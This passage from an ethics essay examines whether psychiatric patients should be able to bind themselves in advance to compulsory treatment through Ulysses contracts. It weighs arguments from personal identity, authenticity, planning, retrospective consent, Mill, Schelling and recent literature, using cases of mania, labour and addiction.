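Stephenson and colleagues found 15 articles that question whether one self can have authority over another. These include one by Jennifer Radden (1992) on the account of advance directives that Brock had developed with Allen Buchanan, and one by Michael Quante (1999). Quante tries to answer the question by distinguishing persistence, which is being the same human individual over time, from biographical identity, which is the personality and values that give someone's life its character. An episode can disrupt biographical identity without affecting persistence, and in his view a person who persists can make arrangements for their own future.

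The identity objection also has a practical reply. When the episode ends, P comes home to the empty flat and owes the money, and his children remember what he did. If the manic man were literally somebody else, P could disown the debts and ask the police to stop him from giving away the furniture. The objection would then give more reason to restrain the manic man, because he would be harming another person.

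Parfit's nobleman is a harder case than P. He expects to become a landowner with different politics but to keep his reason, and he might defend those politics well when he is older. The change would also be permanent, while P's lasts a few months and reverses.

The review treats the worry about ranking past wishes above present ones as a problem for capacity-insensitive directives, and partly for that reason recommends capacity-sensitive ones, which apply only when the patient lacks capacity. This limit does not answer the objection from personal identity, because the psychological connection to the earlier self is weakest in the worst episodes, when the patient is most likely to lack capacity. The answer to that objection has to come from persistence and from who lives with the consequences.

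Parfit argues that a person's psychological connection to her earlier self comes in degrees. If Ruth signs at 30 and has her next episode at 55, she may have changed more over those 25 years than she would between May and a manic episode in June. The identity objection then becomes an argument for keeping the document up to date.

### The authentic self

Precedent autonomy gives weight to a decision because a competent person made it, even if the decision was careless. Many writers instead want the earlier wish to count because it expresses the authentic self. The idea that a directive promotes decisions by the authentic self appears in 18 of the 50 articles, against five for precedent autonomy. *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (Van Willigenburg and Delaere, 2005) defends autonomy as "authenticity", in which a person's deepest concerns, the ones that make them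 who they are, guide what happens to them. It sets aside autonomy as "sovereignty", or control over oneself.

P's children and his music are among the concerns that make him who he is, and mania cuts him off from them. On this view, other people can hold him to those concerns for a while by following his directive, and so protect his autonomy when he controls very little. A directive that he signed on a whim would, on the same view, have much less authority.

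Schelling doubted that any test could identify a patient's authentic self. He describes a patient who pleads at night for an end to an unbearable existence, expresses relief at midday that nobody took the plea seriously, and pleads again the next night. The night self may be in agony and the day self may have a short memory, or the night self may be trapped in a nightmare without realising that it ends at dawn. Schelling concludes that looking for a test may be a mistake, because both selves can be authentic. The bystander then has to be fair to two selves with opposite needs.

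Schelling mentions Elster's suggestion to treat as authentic the self that plans ahead to restrain the other, which typically cares only about the current episode. This test suits P, who writes directives when he is well. When manic, he doesn't write documents forbidding his well self to take medication. The test works badly for someone with anorexia, who may plan meals and excuses weeks ahead as part of the illness.

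A man's friends may have promised to keep him quiet when he is drunk, but when he finally says that he despises his employer, some of them may think he is more honest drunk than sober. The survey respondents who trusted their thinking when unwell may see mania in the same way.

A defender can reply that the earlier wish has authority even if the manic self is real, because some of a person's concerns last for years and the person suffers when an episode damages them. Gergel and Owen's assessor looks for such concerns by comparing the person's current views with their long-held values. But long-held attitudes can come from other people. Stephenson and colleagues note the worry that patients may commit themselves to treatment because they have absorbed the stigma of their illness. If Ruth writes "Admit me early so that I keep my job", she names a concern of her own, but if she writes that people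 like her shouldn't be allowed out, her psychiatrist should ask where she learned that before helping her to sign anything.

### Plans and higher-order desires

Other arguments depend on how a wish fits with a person's other wishes. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want the drug and also want not to want it, so if he takes it, he acts on a desire he rejects. When Ruth is well, she knows that mania will make her want to stay out all night, and she doesn't want that desire to govern what she does. A person who is free in Frankfurt's sense acts on the desires they want to act on, so a doctor who blocks the desire Ruth rejects helps her to be free.

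Frankfurt's hierarchy works best when someone has both desires at once, as the addict does. When Ruth is manic, she may have lost the higher-order desire that conflicts with her new ones. She might even endorse her new desires and say that tablets are for timid people, which is also a higher-order attitude. A doctor therefore needs a reason beyond Frankfurt's hierarchy to prefer the higher-order desire she had in March.

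Planning may give a better reason to follow the earlier wish. Michael Bratman, whose work the reviewers cite for this conception of autonomy, argued that people make plans to settle questions in advance, so that they and others can organise their lives around the answer. A plan would be useless if people reconsidered it with every change of mood. Spellecy's *Reviving Ulysses Contracts* applies this idea to psychiatry. The argument is roughly that Ruth's directive is a plan based on good evidence about her illness, and that a plan should hold unless the person has a real reason to reconsider. An episode that Ruth foresaw when she made the plan is not such a reason, so people who carry out the plan against her refusal are following her own decision. Spellecy also thought that the directive should be irrevocable during the crisis, to protect Ruth from weakness of will.

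Even if Ruth should stick to her plan, it doesn't follow that a doctor may make her. If she plans to run every morning and stays in bed, she may be irrational, but her neighbour may not force her to run. One reply is that a self-binding directive, unlike a private resolution, includes a request that others enforce it. This distinguishes the doctor from the neighbour, whom Ruth never asked, but it works only if her permission is still valid when she later refuses, which brings back the objection about consent.

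Spellecy argues that enforcing some of these contracts is weak paternalism, which means interfering with choices that are not fully the person's own because of some defect in how they make them. Strong paternalism, which people find much harder to defend, means overriding a choice that has no such defect, for the person's own good. But if illness has made Ruth's refusal defective, that defect can justify treating her, and the doctor may not need the plan. If the refusal has no defect, treating her is strong paternalism even if she planned for it. The best reply to this objection is that the plan helps to establish the defect. If Ruth predicted a sudden refusal in detail, along with her reasons for it, the refusal looks much more like a symptom than it would in a patient the doctor knows nothing about. The doctor can then also use the plan to choose the treatment.

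### The life story

Widdershoven and Berghmans's *Advance directives in psychiatric care* (2001) treats a Ulysses contract as part of a continuing story through which patient and doctor try to understand a recurring illness and gain some control over its crises. On this view, people understand a decision by its place in a life. Ruth's refusal in June makes little sense alone, but others can see what is happening and what she would want from them when they consider it alongside her four episodes, the job she nearly lost and the document she wrote with her psychiatrist. They should therefore respond to the whole story rather than to the refusal alone.

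This approach has an advantage over looking for an authentic self, because it includes the manic episodes in the person's story instead of treating them as a stranger's. It also explains why writing the document can help even if nobody ever uses it. Several articles in the review mention the therapeutic effect of drafting, or better communication between patients and professionals.

A manic patient can also give a convincing account of her life: for years she was a frightened woman on tablets, and now she is awake. Doctors need a reason to act on the account she gives when well instead. One reason is that the well account can include the manic episodes, with their dates, pleasures and harms, while the manic account usually has to leave out why she wrote the directive. This is evidence that the well account is more accurate, but it is a weaker reason for forced treatment, because people are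 allowed to break with their own past. Someone who leaves a marriage, a church and a career in one summer has made their life story very hard to follow, but no doctor may detain them for that. A psychiatrist who helped to shape the patient's earlier account of her life is also a poor judge of whether she may depart from it.

So the life story mainly helps a crisis team understand what Ruth meant in March and what she means now. To act against what she says now, the team still needs a reason to think she lacks the capacity to decide.

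### Thanks after the event

Patients who have recovered sometimes thank the people who forced treatment on them. In the 1970s Alan Stone, an American psychiatrist who taught law at Harvard, made such gratitude the test of justified commitment for people who had not signed an advance directive. The idea soon became familiar in commitment law. *Oregon's Civil Commitment Statute* (Bloom, Shore and Treleaven, 1979), a judicial survey, has "Stone's 'Thank-You Theory'" in its title. The argument is that force is wrong because it goes against a person's will, and that a person who approves afterwards, knowing what happened, shows that it didn't go against their considered will.

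The difficulty is that Ruth's doctors must decide weeks before she could thank them. If her actual thanks make the detention right, the doctors can't know when they decide whether they are acting rightly. Two teams could also detain patients for the same reasons, and one would have acted rightly and the other wrongly only because the second team's patient recovered but resented the detention. If a patient died on the ward, it would never be settled whether detaining her was right.

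On Tuesday, the doctors could act on a prediction that Ruth will later approve of having been detained. For recurrent illness this prediction may be a good one, because Ruth has recovered four times and can say what she thought each time. But the doctors also need to know how sure to be before detaining her. Let *p* be the probability that she will approve, and let *k* be how many times worse it is to detain her wrongly than to leave her at home wrongly. Detaining her is the better bet only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, *p* must be above 50%. If wrongful detention is three times as bad, *p* must be above 75%, and if it is nine times as bad, above 90%.

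Ruth is the obvious person to choose *k*, because she knows what detention is like for her and what an untreated episode does to her. Her directive can therefore supply evidence for both numbers, which makes the thank-you theory more plausible for people who have written one than for the patients Stone had in mind. The justification is then the forecast, supported by the directive, and any later thanks only show whether the forecast was accurate.

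Schelling questioned what later thanks prove. He remembered an early film of *Moby Dick* in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab understands the medical facts and begs them not to do it. Schelling first thought this an easy case, since in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards, but then he wondered what his thanks would show. He argued that if someone saved his life by hurting another person, his gratitude would not show that the rescuer had acted rightly. Likewise, the man who thanks the sailors has the benefit and no longer feels the pain. Schelling then imagined the sailors telling him, after he had thanked them, that his other leg was infected. He asked whether he would withdraw his thanks in case they thought he wanted the same done to that leg.

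That test is useful for mania because patients like P do face another episode. P hates compulsory treatment and still asks for it. His approval counts for more than Ahab's would, because he expects to undergo that treatment.

Treatment may also produce the gratitude. A lobotomy might leave a patient placid and thankful, but nobody would take that as a justification. A good reply is that medication returns Ruth to the values she had in March, whereas a lobotomy gives the patient values they never had. But this reply makes her thanks count only because they agree with her earlier wish. And if Ruth says in her next episode that the last admission was an outrage, her doctors will discount that and still count her thanks. They can do so only if they already give more weight to what she thinks when well than to what she thinks when manic. Retrospective endorsement therefore can't establish that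 ranking by itself.

Hallich (2024), in *Ulysses revisited*, accepts part of this, arguing that a Ulysses contract justifies the doctor in using compulsory treatment and protects the doctor from blame and sanctions. But in Hallich's view, whether the treatment was right depends on whether the patient consents to it afterwards. So a doctor can be justified in detaining Ruth and still turn out to have acted wrongly, and ignoring her directive may turn out to have been right if she later approves. Hallich concludes that these contracts, unlike advance directives for dementia, should not bind doctors morally or legally.

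The distinction between a blameless decision and a right one is worth keeping. A doctor who follows a valid directive in good faith deserves protection from punishment, but a patient who afterwards feels wronged deserves a better answer than that she signed it. Hallich's test of retrospective consent can only be applied after the decision, so a doctor who wants to do right has to predict whether the patient will later consent. P probably will, since he has complained that "they'll leave me on the street, to get worse and worse". If retrospective consent decides what is right, doctors who ignore his directive will very probably do wrong. A strong reason to follow a directive falls short of a duty but goes well beyond permission. This matters for P because his main problem is doctors who are permitted to follow his directive and don't.

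### Selling one's freedom and changing one's mind

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended people's right to make bad choices for themselves, but he made an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill argued that we respect a person's contracts because we respect his liberty, so a contract that ends his liberty removes the reason for enforcing it. Stephenson and colleagues report that critics use the same argument against self-binding directives, since patients would be giving up the liberty that the document's validity depends on.

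The comparison fails for most directives on Mill's own terms. Mill objected that the slave gives up all future use of his liberty by a single act, whereas Ruth gives up three weeks of hers. She can revise or revoke the document whenever she has capacity, and she expects to have more liberty afterwards than an untreated episode would leave her. Mill also quoted with respect Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that engagements involving personal services should not bind beyond a limited time, and a directive with an end date meets that condition. Schelling points out that army enlistment is another accepted contract that people can't leave when they feel like it.

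Mill's argument is stronger against a directive's revocation procedure than against its duration. Ruth may revoke her directive when she has capacity, but someone else decides whether she has it. If the psychiatrist who detained her wrongly decides that she lacks it, she can neither leave nor cancel the directive under which she is held. When Schelling imagined legally binding contracts of self-restraint, he saw that if he screamed to be let out, someone would have to check what he was screaming about. For Ruth, that person should not be the psychiatrist or anyone who answers to the psychiatrist.

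People also have a right to change their minds, and they needn't have good reasons. Schelling imagines someone who has arranged to pay a penalty if anyone catches him smoking, and then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. Ruth might decide in May, while well, that she would rather risk her job than go back to that ward. If she puts off revising the form and becomes manic in June, her refusal will sound like a symptom even though it is her considered view.

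Under Gergel and Owen's model, doctors would honour her decision if she had recorded it, and they might learn of it by asking her sister and her friends, but sometimes nobody will know. Every advance directive carries this risk, including the Jehovah's Witness's, and nobody could decide anything in advance without accepting it. The risk is more serious when the document authorises force, because a mistake then means that doctors hold a woman down to carry out a wish she no longer has.

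### Which self the law should side with

Schelling asked what the law, rather than a doctor or a friend, should do when a person's earlier and later wishes conflict. He found that American law in 1982 hardly recognised the problem. He couldn't go to a "fat farm" and legally bind the managers to keep him there when he asked to leave. Dr Jekyll could ask someone to lock him up for his own good, but when Mr Hyde said "let me out", they had to let him out.

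He explained that a contract needs a second party. If Ruth promises a bank to repay a loan, the bank can hold her to it because it has its own interest in being repaid. If she promises herself to stop smoking, she can release herself at any time. Schelling, following the legal scholar Charles Fried, calls this second kind of promise a vow and notes that it has no legal standing. A self-binding directive is addressed to a hospital, but it is close to a vow because the hospital has no interest of its own in holding Ruth to it. Under ordinary contract principles, she and the hospital could agree to cancel it. To make it binding, the law would have to create a new kind of contract that Ruth could not release the hospital from.

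Schelling thought the law had a gap, since it allowed people to bind themselves to others but not to protect themselves from themselves. He was still reluctant to fill it, because a rule that simply enforced whichever commitment came first could let the wrong self act first. If P, manic and persuasive, signed an irrevocable document forbidding anyone ever to give him medication again, a rule that treated his two selves alike would enforce it. To avoid that, the law would have to choose the approved self, which Schelling regarded as a much more serious step than recognising a person's right to bind himself. For psychiatry, the obvious safeguard is to require capacity at signing, which would exclude the manic document without anyone having to decide which P is the real one. But this works only as well as assessors can judge capacity, and P can be convincing in the first days of an episode.

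Schelling also distrusted his own judgment on the matter. In discussing the person who won't get out of bed, he remarks that he writes only when he is awake, so the self that prefers bed has no representative. Similarly, nobody writes a directive, or an article about directives, in the middle of an episode. The articles may still be right, but this is a reason to take the minority who defend their unwell thinking more seriously than their numbers suggest. Schelling ended by recommending cautious experiments with legal forms of self-binding, and thought it might take generations to agree on a philosophy for them.

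The economist Robert Sugden gives the clearest case against ranking the earlier preference first. He proposes opportunity as a standard for public policy that doesn't assume people have consistent preferences. By this standard, people should be able to satisfy whatever preferences they have when they choose. Christian Schubert objects in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) that the standard presupposes people who dismiss any kind of self-constraint, and that such a person makes a poor role model. Sugden's reply, which has the same main title, defends what he calls the responsible agent. This person regards their future preferences as their own, even if they don't yet know what those preferences will be or now wish they would be different, and leaves future decisions until the time comes. In Sugden's formal theory, an opportunity now to restrict one's later opportunities therefore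 has no value.

Sugden also argues that if people in a competitive market will pay for devices that restrain them, others will sell devices for escaping, because the same customers will later pay for those. Self-restraint therefore sometimes works only if the law forbids a voluntary transaction. In Ruth's case, the law would have to forbid the hospital to discharge her when she asks. Sugden thinks the state should be slow to impose such bans on the ground that somebody once wanted them.

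He also concedes that some people would choose external constraints, for example against impulses to use addictive products, and that this isn't always irresponsible in the ordinary sense. His standard may need amending for such cases, though he believes they are exceptional. He is mainly concerned with shoppers who make inconsistent choices, and he doesn't discuss psychosis.

Still, Sugden leaves the choice to a later self, who may deliberate about what there is most reason to do or simply act on a desire. That is reasonable if the later self can make the decision, so an argument for enforcing a self-binding directive on the basis of earlier wishes has to show that they can't. If Ruth can no longer apply what she knows about her illness to herself, she has nobody to leave this decision to for the next few weeks, and her instructions from March are the best evidence of what she would decide.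 If she still can, she is the person to whom Sugden would leave the decision, and the earlier document shows only that she used to want something else. Anyone who wants to override her then needs a justification that doesn't rest on her past wishes, and J. K. Davis tries to provide one in *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract* (2008).

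## Overriding a refusal made with decision-making capacity

If Ruth has lost the capacity to decide about treatment, someone else must decide for her regardless of what she wrote in March, and the directive only helps them choose well. If she still has capacity, doctors must respect her refusal as they would a heart patient's refusal of surgery, unless she meets the ordinary criteria for detention. Doctors who follow a capacity-insensitive directive while she has capacity therefore take away a decision she is able to make.

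They would do so early in an episode, when she has the most to gain from treatment because she still has a job to lose. In the invented calculation about her warning signs, a directive that applies regardless of capacity would send her to hospital in all 15 weeks when the alarm was correct but she could still decide for herself.

Courts hold people to contracts they have come to regret. But the law article *Binding Future Selves* (2014) points out that judges have made exceptions on matters of great personal significance. Those matters probably include what a nurse may inject into someone's body.

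### Looking forward instead of back

Davis accepts that some people with mental illness can refuse treatment competently, and that others have a moral duty to respect their refusal. He thinks doctors respect a patient's autonomy by looking forward and acting so that the patient can shape his circumstances as he wishes over time. He rejects doing what the patient used to want because it looks backward, and he considers giving the patient what he wants right now too narrow because the patient's life continues beyond today.

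Davis concludes that doctors who enforce a directive respect the patient's autonomy even while they override her competent refusal, because she will live with the consequences. If doctors leave Ruth alone on a Tuesday in June, she gets what she wants that day but may spend the next two years looking for another school that will employ her. She can control any single day of an episode without a directive, but she needs an enforceable one to control how the year turns out.

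On this account, the March document matters regardless of its age because Ruth used it to plan for July, when she will still be the same person. Davis excludes patients whose illness disrupts their personal identity, and he thinks they are rarer than the philosophical literature suggests.

The weak point is the phrase "as the agent wishes over time", because Ruth's wishes conflict over time. On Tuesday she may also be planning ahead, and may want to spend the summer starting a theatre company, knowing that she could lose the job as a result. Davis needs a reason to let the March plan, rather than the June plan, shape her future.

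One possible reason to favor Ruth's March wish over her June wish is that she will hold the March view for most of her life. In the earlier calculation, early mania took up 50 of 1,000 weeks. But duration alone can't settle the matter, since a woman who converts to a new religion at forty may act on her new faith although she spent forty years without it. Ruth's case is different because her June wish will probably pass and her March wish will probably return. Davis's argument is therefore strongest for illnesses with a well-known course, and weak where nobody can say whether the change will last.

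In *Binding the Self*, Andrew Franklin-Hall (2023) proposes a stricter condition, that a person has authority to bind herself only insofar as her earlier instruction expresses, better than her later refusal does, the values she still has when she refuses. If Ruth on Tuesday still loves teaching and still hates to frighten her children, the directive may express her values better than her refusal does. If she no longer cares about teaching, the part of the directive that rests on her love of it has no authority, however carefully she wrote it.

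Under Franklin-Hall's condition, the present Ruth matters, and a psychiatrist can at least ask her about it. But the condition also requires the psychiatrist to judge whether a competent woman is acting well by her own values. Doctors don't normally get to make that judgment, and many healthy people don't act well by their own values.

### The slide into relapse

Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, describe recurrent illness as a cycle of remission, spiralling and relapse. They base their argument on spiralling, when early symptoms have returned but prompt treatment could still prevent a relapse. Their example, taken from Spellecy, is Lucy, a microbiology professor with schizophrenia. After a long time without symptoms, Lucy decides she no longer needs her medication. She grows distrustful, then paranoid, disappears, lives on the streets, and ends up under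 arrest and in an emergency room. Medication restores her, she goes back to work, and eventually she stops taking it again.

Many spiralling patients would pass a competence test. Standing and Lawlor argue that doctors should still follow the directive unless there is enough evidence that the patient has genuinely changed her mind. This reverses the usual presumption in favour of a competent person's present choice. They offer four arguments and want readers to weigh them together.

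Standing and Lawlor first claim that competence comes in degrees. People become more competent at the guitar with practice, and a threshold of competence must be a point on some scale. So Ruth may pass a test of competence in June and still be less competent than she was in March. Suppose assessors could score her out of ten, with a pass mark of six, and she scored nine in March and seven in June. Standing and Lawlor suggest that doctors could compare the two scores, or raise the pass mark to eight for people who have signed a directive, because those people signed to guard against this kind of decline.

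A higher threshold for capacity is hard to fit into a law that applies one test to everyone. *Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment* raises this objection for England, where the test is set by statute and judges accept that a competent person may refuse treatment for irrational reasons or for none. Comparing capacity scores would also justify overriding too many decisions if doctors relied on it alone. Most people think more clearly on some days than on others, and nobody thinks a decision made after a good night's sleep should override one made after a bad night.

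Their appeal to people's most meaningful concerns comes close to the argument from the authentic self. Soft paternalism, which Spellecy calls weak paternalism, adds a further argument. If a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in time, a bystander may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him go if he does. Standing and Lawlor compare the spiralling patient to this man, because doctors can't immediately tell whether she has changed her mind or is falling ill. They would have doctors treat her now and let her cancel the directive once she is stable.

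But the bystander lets the man go as soon as he shows that he knows the danger, which takes a minute. Doctors would hold Ruth until treatment had ended the state in which she refused, so she could never act on her refusal while in that state. She might tell them at the door that she remembers all four episodes and accepts the risk, and a bystander who heard the equivalent from the man on the bridge would have to let him cross.

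Standing and Lawlor imagine a modern Ulysses whose ship runs on autopilot. Only a controller on shore, who has promised not to release him until he is past the Sirens, can undo his restraints. Over the radio, Ulysses calmly acknowledges that everyone who tried to reach the Sirens has died, but says this shows only that the attempt is very risky, and that he can't imagine a better death. He may well pass a competence test. Standing and Lawlor think that anyone who would still release him holds the radical position, and that the real question is when to respect such contracts.

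The example does show that rejecting every such contract would do serious harm. But the controller knows that the song caused the wish, that the wish will fade within the hour, and that release means death, whereas a psychiatrist can only estimate how likely the equivalent claims are. The test that Ulysses passes also leaves out appreciation, the ability to apply the facts to oneself, though it covers understanding, remembering, reasoning and communicating. Some spiralling patients would pass that test but fail one that included appreciation, and a capacity-sensitive directive already covers them.

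Standing and Lawlor's remaining argument is that failing to treat can be as serious a wrong as forcing treatment. Doctors usually regard forcing treatment as worse, and Standing and Lawlor agree in general. But they describe a father who wants his two-week-old daughter dead and starves her instead of smothering her because he believes letting someone die is less bad than killing. Starving her is no better, because she depends on him and he has a duty to care for her. Similarly, a doctor has a duty to a patient who foresaw this situation and asked for help, so ignoring her directive could amount to neglect. Standing and Lawlor concede that this argument alone does not show which of the two serious wrongs is worse. To settle that, they rely on their other arguments and on evidence that early treatment shortens recovery.

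### Telling a change of mind from a relapse

This proposal depends on recognising a genuine change of mind. Standing and Lawlor contrast two versions of a patient called Jack. In one, he makes an appointment to cancel his directive and explains why. In the other, the police have arrested him, a friend reports that he has stopped his medication, and he insists to his psychiatrist that he is fine. They think someone who had really changed his mind would have acted like the first Jack. They would have the psychiatrist and a third party look for signs that he has rationally reconsidered his plan.

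The contrast is useful evidence, but it is limited because people put off paperwork. It also leaves the serious problem of false alarms. About half of Ruth's alarms were false, and under a capacity-insensitive directive, passing a capacity assessment no longer keeps her at home. Standing and Lawlor would let her revoke the directive unless someone judges her incompetent or spiralling, but the evidence of spiralling may be the same short nights and spending that raised the false alarm. The inquiry into her reasons would then have to catch all the false alarms that the capacity assessment caught before.

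Their other safeguards would reduce the damage. Several resemble Gergel and Owen's conditions for signing, but a medical and legal body would also have to approve the document. They also adopt Dresser's idea of a clause stating when the patient would like the directive to lapse. Ruth might write that she accepts being kept on a ward but that staff should give up the plan if carrying it out would require physical restraint. Such a clause seems close to essential for a patient who refuses with capacity, since she is the one who knows how much force she was agreeing to.

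### Sharing the power to decide

Bielby proposes a way to involve someone else in the decision without handing it to the doctors. He separates two meanings that "capacity" often covers: decisional competence, which is a person's ability to make a choice, and legal capacity, which in his sense is the power to make a choice that the law will recognise. Ruth can keep her full decisional competence and still arrange to share her legal capacity with a trusted person, who supports her both when she creates the directive and when the time comes to apply it. Bielby outlines two legal models with different amounts of support.

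Sharing the decision might work roughly like a bank account that needs two signatures. Ruth could agree in March that, for three weeks after her signs appear, she may cancel the directive only with her sister's agreement. She would still take part in the decision, and the law would not have to call her incompetent or rank an earlier Ruth above a later one. Bielby denies that anyone has rights against a later self, because the earlier and later selves are the same person. In his view, Ruth waives part of her right to choose in one future situation. He also distinguishes constraining a later choice from making the earlier one irrevocable. English judges don't allow irrevocable advance directives.

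This is kinder than overriding Ruth outright, but if her sister says no, hospital staff still have to stop a competent woman from leaving. The sister would also have the hard job of enforcing the document against someone who could argue back. An independent advocate might do better than a relative, but would know less about Ruth.

### Patients who ask for compulsion in an emergency unit

Lundahl and colleagues reject binding arrangements for people with borderline personality disorder, a condition that brings rapid changes of emotion, repeated crises and strong impulses towards self-harm. They first cite two studies in Stockholm, one based on interviews with psychiatrists. Patients sometimes arrive at an emergency unit and agree to admission only if it is compulsory, because they fear they won't resist suicidal impulses if they are free to leave. Swedish mental health law doesn't provide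 for this, but most of the psychiatrists in the studies recognised the practice. The patient makes the request in the middle of the crisis, and the expected refusal may come only hours later.

Lundahl and colleagues argue that these patients can generally decide about their own treatment, even in a crisis. They usually understand their condition, have no delusions, and respond to reasoning. Small studies of patients on wards and in emergency units support this. So does a large American study from the 1990s, in which most people with schizophrenia or depression could make treatment decisions and incapacity was associated more with disorganised thinking than with delusions alone. The law also presumes competence, so Lundahl and colleagues hold that a slight reduction should leave the decision with the patient. Neither strong emotion nor the patient's fear of what she will do tomorrow proves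 incapacity.

One of the five arguments for binding that Lundahl and colleagues consider is that brain processes deprive these patients of free will. They reply that the existence of free will is disputed, that people can act autonomously by acting on their own desires, whatever caused them, and that the argument would also justify detaining healthy people. Other writers call the arrangement self-paternalism, since the patient chooses it. Lundahl and colleagues answer that staff will still have to override a patient who is probably competent by then, and will be responsible for any restraint and forced medication. They reject the argument that patients lack capacity because the incapacity is doubtful, and the argument based on the authentic self because nobody can identify authentic desires reliably enough to detain people over them.

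The last, practical argument is that a doctor at night may think it safer to detain a suicidal patient who threatens to leave. Lundahl and colleagues respond that detention may not be safe. There is no evidence that admission protects these patients from suicide, and according to British guidelines, taking over responsibility may weaken their ability to look after themselves. Detention could also teach a patient that threatening suicide is how to get help. Lundahl and colleagues cite findings that people who use crisis services have a higher later risk of suicide, but this is weak evidence of harm because the people at greatest risk use those services most. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether a detention lasting only until the next day does all this damage.

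They take no position on other diagnoses, but they allow that self-binding may suit illnesses whose episodes take away competence, such as mania. This concession supports P's directive only in the weeks when he has lost capacity. Their objection to self-paternalism still applies in full in the first days, when he may still have it.

Their reply about free will applies equally to bipolar disorder. So does the presumption that a slightly impaired patient still decides, which counts directly against Standing and Lawlor's higher threshold for capacity. Their worry about self-protective doctors also applies, since a psychiatrist afraid of blame may find it easier to follow a signed directive than to defend leaving Ruth at home. The argument about benefit mostly doesn't apply. Compulsory admission has doubtful value in borderline personality disorder, whereas P's clinicians have about twenty admissions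 to learn from, and Ruth's directive names drugs that have worked for her. P also makes his request when he is well, unlike the Stockholm patients.

### An epidural in labour

*Ethics round table* (Wilkinson, Teli and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient, Felicity, who is expecting her first baby and doesn't want an epidural. Suppose she adds to her birth plan that the staff should refuse her one even if she begs for it, and seven hours into labour she does.

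*The Ulysses contract in obstetrics* accepts that labour can reduce a woman's ability to make and communicate decisions, and that a birth plan can therefore be a kind of Ulysses contract. It concludes that a woman's clear choice in labour should still replace her earlier one, and most people would probably agree. Yet Felicity was more competent when she wrote her plan, so a drop in competence can't by itself give the earlier wish priority. Staff would also only have to withhold something to follow the plan, not use force, so the conclusion can't rest on a dislike of force.

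Pain explains much of the difference between Felicity's case and P's. Refusing Felicity the epidural leaves her in severe pain that she is asking to have relieved. She had never felt that pain when she wrote the plan, so she now knows something important that she didn't know then. P's position is nearly the reverse, because he knows from experience both what he fears and what he asks for.

If Felicity had instead been through two previous labours, asked for an epidural late in each, and regretted it both times, her plan would be better informed and deserve more attention. Staff might remind her of it and suggest waiting a little. *Isn't it a woman's prerogative to change her mind?* (Ben 2019) describes a range of pain relief from massage and warm water to nitrous oxide and opioids, so they could also offer something milder first. If she still wanted the epidural, it would be cruel to refuse,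 because her past experience would not lessen her present pain.

The harm from following her present wish is also modest. She loses the birth she hoped for, which she can't repeat, but her home and job are unaffected. Labour is also short, so a bad choice made during it has little time to do further damage. An untreated manic episode can last for months, and the person risks new losses every day.

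The round table's other patient, Rosa, is a case in which a refusal could also harm someone else. She had a traumatic emergency caesarean and wants her second baby at home, and she says she would not permit forceps or a caesarean under any circumstances. The obstetricians in the discussion put the chance that her old scar will tear in labour at about 1 in 200, and the chance of stillbirth if it tears at home at more than one in two. They say the staff should revisit any advance refusal in an emergency. If the scar tears and Rosa agrees to surgery, nobody should consider holding her to the plan, because doing so could kill her and the baby.

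Other people's interests sometimes favour the earlier request over the present wish. Ruth's children would probably be better off if she went to hospital early. But if the danger to them were serious enough, the law could allow intervention without any directive, and if it isn't, a competent mother may ordinarily make decisions that upset her children. Their interests strengthen the case for following the request she made in March, but would not be enough without it.

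### A locked door before the craving

A person with an addiction may ask a clinic, before craving starts, to lock him in. Clinicians generally regard people with addictions as competent, so holding him would mean overriding a competent demand to leave, which seems to present the same conflict between past and present preferences. Chrisoula Andreou (2008), in *Making a Clean Break*, argues that for some kinds of addictive behaviour the clinic need not favour his past preferences, because it can justify holding him by what he cares about during the craving.

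Andreou's later book *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* illustrates the structure with saving for retirement. At every age, a woman wants to retire in comfort but would rather her later selves did the saving. Each decision to spend makes little difference, but together they leave her unable to retire in comfort.

In a hypothetical example, a man craves a drug on each of 30 evenings. Each time he uses it, he gains 3 units of pleasure that evening and loses 6 units of health and money later. He counts everything after tonight at 40% of its value. Using tonight looks worthwhile to him because he gains 3 and loses only 2.4. Using tomorrow looks like a mistake because, tonight, he counts the pleasure as 1.2 and the loss as 2.4. So he wants to use tonight and stop tomorrow, and he thinks the same thing every evening.

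If the clinic asks him, during the first evening's craving, to choose between a door locked for all 30 evenings and a door open for all of them, he does better with the locked door, by his own valuation at that moment. The open door gains him 0.6 tonight but loses him 1.2 on each of the other 29 evenings. When he demands to leave, he is asking for an exception tonight, and he would ask for the same exception tomorrow. On every evening but the last, keeping the door locked for the remaining evenings serves his concerns at the time better than leaving it open.

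This defence works only while he still has the long-term goal. If he decides, with a clear head, that he prefers a life with the drug, the clinic can no longer appeal to a concern he still has. Bell, in *Thwarting the diseased will*, points out that Ulysses contracts assume a split between a rational present self and an irrational future one, and a clinic that takes this for granted could dismiss a real change of mind as craving.

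Early mania sometimes has the structure that Andreou describes. P might say in the first days that he wants to keep his flat and will go into hospital next week, once he has finished something important. His doctors could then hold him to his plan for the sake of something he still wants. If he says that he has never been healthier and that the flat was a prison, they lose that justification, though by then he may well have lost the capacity to decide. A psychiatrist would learn more from these answers than from his refusal, and the answers also bear on Franklin-Hall's condition.

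Even then, the length and severity of the restriction matter. Ruth could ask her sister to keep her bank card for two weeks, or ask her head teacher to hold any resignation letter for the same period. These measures prevent losses that are hard to undo, do her little harm if the alarm is false, and don't require anyone to touch her. It seems reasonable to enforce them against a competent protest if the people involved agreed to it beforehand. Three weeks on a ward with compulsory quetiapine is much harder to justify while she can still explain why she doesn't want it. The arguments for binding a competent patient support little more than a short stay without medication, long enough for someone independent to hear her reasons.

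## What the law lets patients bind themselves to

P's psychiatrist might accept every argument for following P's directive and still have no legal power to act on it. The crisis team needs to know whether the directive lets them use force, whether P can revoke it by phone, who must approve his admission, and who is liable for a mistake. The answers depend heavily on where P lives.

*An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy* (Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reviews the law of eleven jurisdictions and finds that lawmakers tend to regulate psychiatric advance directives more strictly than directives about physical illness, and to give them less force. Northern Ireland and New South Wales have no legal provisions for psychiatric directives. The table covers eight of the other nine.

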